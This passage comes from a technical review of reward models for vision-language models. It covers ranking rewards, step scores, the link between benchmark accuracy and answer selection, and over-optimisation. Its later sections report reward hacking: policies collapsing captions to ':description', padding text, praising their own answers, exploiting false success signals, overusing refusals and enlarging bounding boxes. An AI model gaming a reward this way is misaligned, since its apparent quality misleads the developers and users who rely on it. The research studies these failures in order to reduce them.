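| With separate scores | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| With ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost none of the gain was in right answers with supporting reasoning. The share of right answers with supporting reasoning peaked at about 51.2% early in training and then declined, so stopping early would have preserved some of the improvement.

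#### How the ranking changes the reward

If $K$ solutions to a question are right, and solution $i$ ranks above $b_i$ of them and ties with $c_i$, its ranking score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \frac{1}{2}c_i}{K-1}$$

The program subtracts the average ranking score from each right solution's ranking score and adds the result to the reward of 1 for a right answer. Suppose four of eight solutions are right, and the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last. Their ranking scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The four wrong solutions get 0. D's reward equals the group's average of 0.5, so GRPO does not reinforce D, but D still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer. With an answer-only reward, GRPO would reinforce all four right solutions equally.

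The poor result for step scores doesn't rule out step-level rewards in general. The process reward model was smaller than the text judge, and its scores, unlike the ranking, gave wrong solutions credit for plausible steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that the policy's solutions became too different from those the process reward model had learned from. *StructReward* (2026) rewards intermediate results that pass a check, as well as the final answer.

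The ranking judge isn't given the image either. It can detect that a solution derives 50° and then answers 20°, but it can't detect a misread graph. The measure of unsupported answers also compares the reasoning only with the answer. The improvement from 47.4% to 54.7% therefore shows that the reasoning became more consistent, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning described the images more accurately.

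### When step scores beat a single score

Ong and colleagues used the same process reward model in three ways: to choose the best next step as the policy generated a solution, to score finished solutions by averaging their step scores, and to give each finished solution one overall score. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on four benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3-12B | Gemma 3-27B |
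|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50.2 | 47.7 | 51.3 |
| Best next step | 51.7 | 52.1 | 58.9 |
| Average of step scores | 51.0 | 52.7 | 57.5 |
| One overall score | 54.6 | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| Majority vote | 53.5 | 53.2 | 59.7 |

The single score did best of the three methods, even though the judge had trained only on steps. Averaged step scores did worse than majority voting for all three policies, the opposite of the VisualPRM result. Ong and colleagues found that averaging let too many faulty solutions through, and suggested that the judge had seen too few wrong steps in training. Choosing step by step can also fail, because the step that looks best at the time may not lead to the best solution.

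Liu and colleagues conclude from research on language models that step scores often help in choosing among finished solutions if the step labels are reliable. They consider the benefit of step scores less clear in reinforcement learning, where a policy can exploit noisy scores.

The visual evidence fits this fairly well. Step scores helped most clearly when VisualPRM chose among many solutions, especially those by InternVL2.5, the model family that had written its training data. With untrained judges or unfamiliar solutions, they helped little or inconsistently, and a single score for the whole solution often did as well or better. A developer who only needs to select answers should therefore compare step scores with both an outcome score and a majority vote on the policy's own solutions. Step scores are more useful for finding the error in a solution, but only if the judge can read the diagram.

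## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts better selection and training

Developers usually compare judges by benchmark accuracy, but they need a judge that picks good answers or helps train a good policy. Two benchmark papers found that judges with higher scores also did better at Best-of-N selection. Research from October 2026 found that this relationship did not hold among small judges with similar scores. There is less direct evidence about training, where a policy can learn to exploit a judge that works well for selection.

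### Evidence that higher scores mean better selection

Li, Wei and colleagues tested the link between benchmark accuracy and answer selection on MMMU-Pro, which also supplied some of the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench. Two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each wrote eight answers to every question, and six judges chose among them by comparing answers in pairs. Judges with higher accuracy on VL-RewardBench improved the models' accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.946 for Qwen2-VL's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision's, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

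Hu and colleagues ran a similar test with seven judges and one outside benchmark for each of the four tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2. For each task, a stronger and a weaker model each produced eight candidates per prompt, and the judge chose one by knockout tournament, which takes only seven comparisons. The correlation between a judge's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the outside benchmark score of the candidates it chose was above 0.8 for every task and model. Selection with GPT-5 as judge raised the score of the image generator FLUX from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, a test of text-to-image generation, and that of GPT-4o from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning.

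These correlations are imprecise because they come from so few judges. With six judges, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.946, and from 0.40 to 0.99 for 0.914. With seven judges, the interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from 0.12 to 0.97. All the tests found a relationship in the same direction, so it is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

The judges also differed widely in ability, which makes a correlation easier to find. The 16 models that Li, Wei and colleagues tested on VL-RewardBench scored between 28% and 67%. If the correlation is $r$ in a varied group of judges, and the scores in another group are only $k$ times as spread out, the correlation in the second group will be

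$$r' = \frac{kr}{\sqrt{k^2r^2 + 1 - r^2}}$$

provided the same linear relationship holds, with the same scatter around it. Suppose $r$ is 0.93 among judges whose scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Among judges with a standard deviation of 2 points, $k$ is 1/6 and the correlation falls to 0.39. The benchmark could then identify a weak judge but would say little about which of several close competitors to use.

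#### Judges that can solve the question

A strong VLM can answer many exam questions itself, then pick the candidate that agrees with its answer. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so this ability could explain much of the 16.8-point gain. If so, VL-RewardBench accuracy would predict the gain partly because both depend on general ability. Comparing the gains with each judge's own accuracy on MMMU-Pro would help to separate the effect of general ability from that of skill at judging.

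A developer who can afford to run GPT-4o on every question could use its answers directly, and the gain is weak evidence of how well a judge will select answers to questions it can't solve. GPT-5 may also have succeeded on EMMA by working out the answers itself. Its success with FLUX is harder to explain this way, because an image prompt has no single correct answer. But automatic metrics measured that improvement, and a judge that scores images as a metric does would appear to select well.

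### A judge trained on edited captions

The main evidence against relying on benchmark scores comes from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Li, Fan and colleagues trained the linear judge described earlier, which learns to score real captions above altered copies, on unchanged Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. The judge for the 2-billion-parameter model has only 2,048 weights. It averages the hidden states over all the words in the answer, using a middle layer of the model instead of the last one. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter model, using the middle layer raised the score by 5.8 points on the benchmark categories the researchers used to compare judges.

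The training pairs contain no human preferences. The better answer in each pair is a caption from a public dataset, and the worse answer is usually an edited copy of it. An edit might change "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence", reorder the sentences, or replace the end of the caption with the end of another. In 8% of the pairs used for most experiments, the worse answer is the caption of a different image.

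The table compares these heads with GPT-4o, and its figures are percentages. The Multimodal RewardBench figures cover the released pairs, except for GPT-4o's social-bias figure, which comes from the original benchmark paper.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench | Social-bias pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B head | 66.9 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 99.8 |
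| 4B head | 68.0 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 95.1 |
| 8B head | 68.2 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| 32B head | 72.4 | 81.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 67.6 | 72.8 | 74.8 |

All four heads beat GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench, only the 32B head scores higher than GPT-4o, and the margin is too small to establish that it is better. The researchers used Multimodal RewardBench to choose the layer, so VL-RewardBench is the fairer test of the method.

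#### A safety score that followed answer length

On the social-bias pairs, the 2B head is almost perfect and the 8B head gets more than four fifths wrong, although both were trained on the same kind of edits. Li, Fan and colleagues traced this to answer length, since preferring shorter answers helped on these pairs. In a set of shorter training runs, the 2B head's scores correlated negatively with answer length (−0.57) and the 8B head's correlated positively (+0.44).

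About two thirds of the edited captions were the same length as the originals, and most of the rest were shorter. The heads still learned something about length. The loss also compares each caption with edited captions of other images, which can differ in length.

The social-bias pairs reverse the ranking of the 2B and 8B heads. They make up about 11% of the released benchmark, enough to give the 2B head an advantage of nearly 9 points. Without them and the short visual questions, the 8B head leads 65.8% to 60.2%. A developer who looked only at the overall scores would choose the 2B head and might think it was good at avoiding social bias.

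#### Two heads with nearly the same score

Li, Fan and colleagues then trained two 2B heads on different subsets of the edited captions, each with 15,000 pairs. They chose the subsets using CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. One head learned from edits that hardly changed CLIP's match score, and the other from the edits that lowered it most.

The two heads scored nearly the same on Multimodal RewardBench, 59.7% and 60.3%, excluding the social-bias pairs and short visual questions. But they showed different strengths on VL-RewardBench. On the hallucination pairs, the first scored 72.0% and the second 78.4%. On the reasoning pairs, the first scored 63.4% and the second 56.8%. The 6.4-point gap on hallucination is unlikely to be chance, given 749 pairs, but the reasoning gap is less certain because there are only 317 pairs.

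The reason the heads differed is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, while the captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs, the edit came after the part that CLIP could read, and the pairs with no change in CLIP's score came from this group. The heads may therefore differ because one learned from edits near the end of captions and the other from edits near the beginning, not because the errors were less visible in one set.

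### When benchmark rank failed to predict selection

For the selection tests, Li, Fan and colleagues had 2- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models produce 16 answers per prompt. The prompts were requests for captions, questions from existing visual benchmarks, and 500 hard questions that Anthropic's Claude had written about photos. The table shows percentage accuracy on the hard questions. The untrained selector picks the answer to which an unmodified VLM assigns the highest probability.

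| Selection method | Answers by the 2B model | Answers by the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Untrained selector | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B head | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect selector | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The 8B head scores 1.3 points higher than the 2B head on VL-RewardBench. It also did better on the 2B model's answers, but the 2B head did better on the 8B model's answers. The benchmark gap is smaller than the sampling error, so it gave little reason to expect either head to do better.

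The 8B policy tended to repeat its mistakes. Its most common answer accounted for 85% of the samples on average but was wrong on about a third of the questions. Majority voting couldn't correct these errors, so any reasonable outside judge had an advantage. The trained 2B head beat majority voting by 10.8 points and the untrained selector beat it by 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance. On MathVista and MMMU, where agreement among samples was a better sign of correctness, majority voting beat the trained heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

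#### Measuring hallucination with CHAIR

For captions, there is no single answer on which to vote. The researchers used CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects that people have marked in the photo. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

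If a caption mentions a bench, a person and a dog but the image has no dog, the per-caption version of CHAIR counts one faulty caption, and the per-object version counts one wrong mention out of three. CHAIR covers only a list of common objects, so it would miss an invented inscription on the bench.

Caption length strongly affects the first version. Suppose 3% of object mentions are wrong, independently of one another. A caption with six mentions has a 17% chance of containing an error, and one with 12 mentions has a 31% chance, even though the error rate per mention is the same. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns that developers can improve CHAIR results by changing how much a model writes. A lower score should therefore come with evidence that the captions still contain the important details.

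Selecting captions with the original heads did not reduce hallucination. On average over four sets of captions, 37.1% mentioned an object that was not in the image when the policy gave its most probable caption. Selection by the 8B head raised this to 39.7%, while a perfect selector would have reached 7.7% with the same pools of captions.

A further test, in which the researchers planted a single error in a caption, helps to explain why. The heads ranked the original above the altered copy at least 93% of the time, but the difference in score was small compared with the differences among the 16 real captions. Detecting an error added to a caption is easier than comparing captions that differ in detail, length and mistakes.

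The training objective points to the same problem. For comparisons between different captions, and without the restriction to a linear head, the ideal score for answer $y$ to prompt $q$ about image $x$ is

$$s(x,q,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x,q)}{\bar q(y\mid x,q)} + C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer among original captions, $\bar q$ is its probability among edited ones, $\beta$ sets the scale and $C$ is a constant. The score measures how much the answer resembles an original caption more than an edited one. A policy's false claim can sound like part of an ordinary caption, in which case this training gives the head little reason to mark it down.

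#### Learning from the policy's own errors

Li, Fan and colleagues therefore trained a 2B head on the policies' own answers. They labelled the candidates right or wrong with simple automatic checks, using known answers for questions and CHAIR for captions. This produced 3,462 pairs, about 70% from questions and the rest from captions.

Selection with this head reduced the average share of captions with an absent object from 37.1% to 32.0%, a reduction of 5.1 CHAIR points (95% interval, 3.1 to 7.1). The reduction was still 4.1 points on a set of caption prompts left out of training. Yet the head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced. Its accuracy on the hallucination pairs was also lower, at 68.8% compared with 76.9%.

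Here, the judge with the lower benchmark score clearly made better selections. But CHAIR both labelled the caption pairs and measured the result, so the head learned the same definition of an error that the test used. The head may have learned to choose captions that mention fewer of the listed objects. Testing whether the chosen captions kept the correct details would show how useful the improvement is.

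Benchmark accuracy did not always fall, either. The paper's abstract reports lower scores on every reward benchmark, but the 2B head's accuracy on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%. Further training the original 4B head on checked errors raised its VL-RewardBench score from 68.0% to 69.0%, while a 4B head trained from scratch on those errors scored much lower, at 61.6%. The researchers did not report how well the 4B heads selected captions.

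The same approach also helped select generated images. A head trained on 3,000 automatically checked pairs chose images that passed an object detector's test 5.4 percentage points more often than random selection did. The interval, from 0.5 to 10.3 points, is wide because the test used only 160 prompts. The 2B head trained on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than random selection.

### Why the two sets of results differ

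Pairwise accuracy doesn't determine which answer a judge will pick from a group. A judge that ranks the worst of eight answers first but orders the other seven correctly gets 21 of the 28 pairs right, or 75%, yet selects the worst answer. If a judge instead ranks the best answer first and the other seven in reverse order, it selects the best answer with only 25% pairwise accuracy. Real judges are rarely this extreme, but a benchmark with one pair per prompt can't measure which answer a judge would rank first in a larger group.

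The studies disagree partly because they compared different kinds of judges. Li, Wei and colleagues compared general-purpose VLMs, as did Hu and colleagues. These models differ in knowledge, perception and reasoning, and a stronger model tends to do better both on the benchmark and at selection. Li, Fan and colleagues compared heads with similar scores but different training pairs, so the type of error each head had learned to detect mattered more.

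Their results also suggest that very low benchmark scores are informative. One head learned to prefer human captions to the policy's captions. It scored only 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, and in all four caption sets it chose captions with more hallucinations than random selection did. It had apparently learned to recognise human writing, which did not help when every candidate came from a model.

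The tasks and candidates differ too. The gains on MMMU-Pro and EMMA came from questions with correct answers, which a capable judge may know, while the captions had many possible errors and no single correct answer. The benchmark score doesn't reflect these differences or the quality of the alternative to the judge, which also affects how useful the judge is. An outside judge helps when a policy repeats the same wrong answer, but it can add little or do harm when a majority vote is already reliable.

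A sensible procedure would be to use benchmarks to rule out clearly weak judges, then test the rest on groups of answers from the intended policy. The test should compare each judge with a majority vote where possible and with random choice otherwise. This test matters more for judges with similar benchmark scores, because benchmark rank is least informative for them.

### Does a better judge train a better policy?

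The correlations above concern selection, where the policy stays the same. To establish a similar correlation for training, researchers would have to train copies of one policy against many judges and compare the results. None of the multimodal studies described here does this. Li, Fan and colleagues cite text-only research by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

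They also ran a small experiment in which they used DPO to train the 2B policy on pairs of its own answers, chosen in three ways. The table shows the captions it wrote after training, and the last column gives their average length.

| Training pairs | Captions with an absent object, % | Object mentions that were wrong, % | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| Two random answers | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |
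| Best and worst according to the 8B head | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |
| Automatically checked answers | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |

Training with the judge reduced the share of faulty captions the most, from 44.6% to 39.0%, but training on random pairs produced more than half of that reduction. Without this control, the whole reduction would have seemed due to the judge. The judge's remaining advantage of 2.2 points is small for a test with 500 captions, and the captions were also 7% shorter. Training on checked answers did best on the share of wrong mentions, which depends less on caption length, but it used more pairs. None of the three methods clearly changed accuracy on visual questions.

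In earlier experiments with DPO, the scalar judge Skywork-VL Reward and the judge that scores separate criteria also chose pairs that produced equally good policies, although their benchmark scores differed. *Generative RLHF-V*, however, found a larger benefit from a better judge. Reinforcement learning with a generative judge improved four VLMs by 18.1% across seven benchmarks, compared with 5.3% for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method also compared answers within groups to obtain more precise scores, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

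### How too much training can reduce quality

A judge's score is only an estimate of quality. As a policy trains against it, the score can continue to rise after real quality has started to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the training problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big] \le K$$

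The policy is trained to maximise the judge's score for its answers, and $K$ limits how far it can move from the original policy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), true quality at first rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, but fell once $K$ passed a certain point.

A simple curve with this shape is $R(K) = a\sqrt{K} - bK$, where the first term is the benefit of training and the second is the damage from exploiting the judge. It peaks at $K = a^2/(4b^2)$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.1, quality rises until $K$ reaches 25 and returns to its starting value when $K$ reaches 100. The best limit also depends on how many comparisons the developers used to train the judge. They can't find the best limit from the judge's score, because that score may still be rising after quality has started to fall.

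Best-of-N selection applies much less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning. Its divergence from the original policy is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.2 for eight answers and 1.8 for 16. Every answer comes from the unchanged policy, so an exploit that the policy almost never produces is unlikely to appear among the candidates. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to produce that exploit often, so a judge that gives good results in Best-of-N may still be unsafe to train against.

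### Captions that pleased the judge

Some of the clearest examples with learned judges come from caption training. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed the question-answering reward for captions later used in CapRL++. In *CapRL*, they compared it with two learned judges by training the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL policy with each reward, using GRPO. To test the trained policies, a language model that could not see the images answered questions from their captions. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and its average on 11 benchmarks.

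| Reward | ChartQA | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No caption training | 65.6 | 39.9 |
| UnifiedReward, 3B | 54.9 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 42.5 |
| Answers to questions about the image | 80.5 | 48.3 |

UnifiedReward preferred short captions, which the researchers attribute to the many short image descriptions in its training data. The policy's captions became shorter until they consisted only of ":description". The 54.9% on ChartQA probably comes from a version of the policy saved before that point, since ":description" contains no information about a chart, but that version's captions had already become less informative.

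Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the opposite preference, and the policy learned to add long passages unrelated to the image. The average still rose by 2.6 points, so the captions had gained some useful information along with the padding. A policy can improve while exploiting a judge, and developers would need to examine the answers and an outside measure to notice both effects.

The question-answering reward worked much better, matching the average of the untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. To make the questions depend on the image, the researchers kept only those that a small VLM answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. They also shuffled the answer options and averaged over several questions. The comparison favored this method because the test measured captions in almost the same way as the reward.

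A separate experiment makes the result more convincing. The researchers captioned images with the trained policy, then trained new VLMs on those captions. For one set of images, the new VLM averaged 58.7% across 12 benchmarks, compared with 56.7% for a VLM trained on existing captions of the same images. The captions were therefore useful outside the question-answering test, although the experiment did not include captions from the policies trained against learned judges.

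#### Self-praise and false success

Statements about an answer's quality can also affect a generative judge's score. In a deliberately overfitted setting, *Generative RLHF-V* found that policies learned to praise their own answers and received high rewards for it. This fits the earlier finding that plausible explanations make judges more lenient. The self-praise appeared only after the policy had trained against the judge, so a static benchmark would miss the problem if its answers contained none.

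The damage from reward errors is easier to measure in robot tasks, because a simulator can record whether the robot succeeded. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used an existing VLM to detect success from images. In a nut-assembly task, the VLM often signaled success too early. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

This failure can occur from the start of training. If every early attempt fails, any reward for success is a false positive, so training can reinforce only the judge's errors. The judge's overall accuracy could still be high, because it may correctly reject nearly all of these attempts. For such tasks, the false-positive rate is therefore more informative than average accuracy. The paper addresses the problem by using demonstrations to improve the judge's prompt.

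#### What experiments with simpler rewards add

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied over-optimisation across more models and training methods. Most of its rewards are simple rules, so the results show how policies exploit a poor reward but not how often learned judges have the same faults. The main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, compared the policy's answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

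One rule was based only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. The evaluator classified 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter policy's answers under this rule as reward hacking. The rate was lower for a 32-billion-parameter policy, at 18.3%, but 54.9% of its answers were still worse than before. Adding a check for keywords from the correct answer reduced hacking to 25.5% for the smaller model and 11.9% for the larger one. Average answer quality improved at every model size with the keyword check, but fell even for the largest policy without it.

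The researchers also tested whether checking visual evidence improves a reward. When a program looked for words naming relevant objects, hacking by the 2B policy rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. When a VLM checked the evidence on chart questions, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether the extra evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. That is plausible, since a policy can mention the right object without looking for it, but the two tests used different tasks as well as different checks. The same VLM also checked the chart answers in training and evaluated the results, so its errors would be hard to detect.

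To see whether training created new failures, Yao and colleagues examined the answers whose reward had increased. In several settings, hacking was more common among these answers than among all answers. This is a useful warning sign because it shows that the reward gains came disproportionately from bad answers. Detecting it requires a second evaluator, and developers should choose one with different weaknesses from the reward.

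### Changing how rewards enter training

Some failures come from how the algorithm uses scores. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, scores of 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, namely about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the small differences in the first group are noise, that noise affects training as much as the large differences in the second.

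*Pref-GRPO* (2025) found this problem in image generation. With the older reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The paper proposes comparing images in pairs within each group, which spread the rewards out more and preserved the generator's original style. The same arithmetic applies to text answers, but pairwise comparisons don't remove a judge's bias. A judge that always prefers the longer of two answers will still train the policy to write more.

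Other methods limit how far training can move the policy or add a reward for avoiding a known fault. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) covers an extra reward that detects visual artefacts and a method that adjusts the limit on the policy according to uncertainty. An extra reward can be exploited too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes policies that enlarge the boxes they draw around objects to increase the measured overlap with the correct box. One method raises the required overlap during training, so a rough box eventually stops earning a reward.

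The choice of algorithm can also change how quickly a policy finds an exploit. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. The hacking rate was 48 to 53% with GRPO and 67 to 68% with RLOO, a related method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. With a third method, DAPO, the rate was 67.2% for a 2B policy and 45.5% for an 8B one. Even the lowest of these rates is high, so a developer can't rely on the algorithm to make up for a bad reward.
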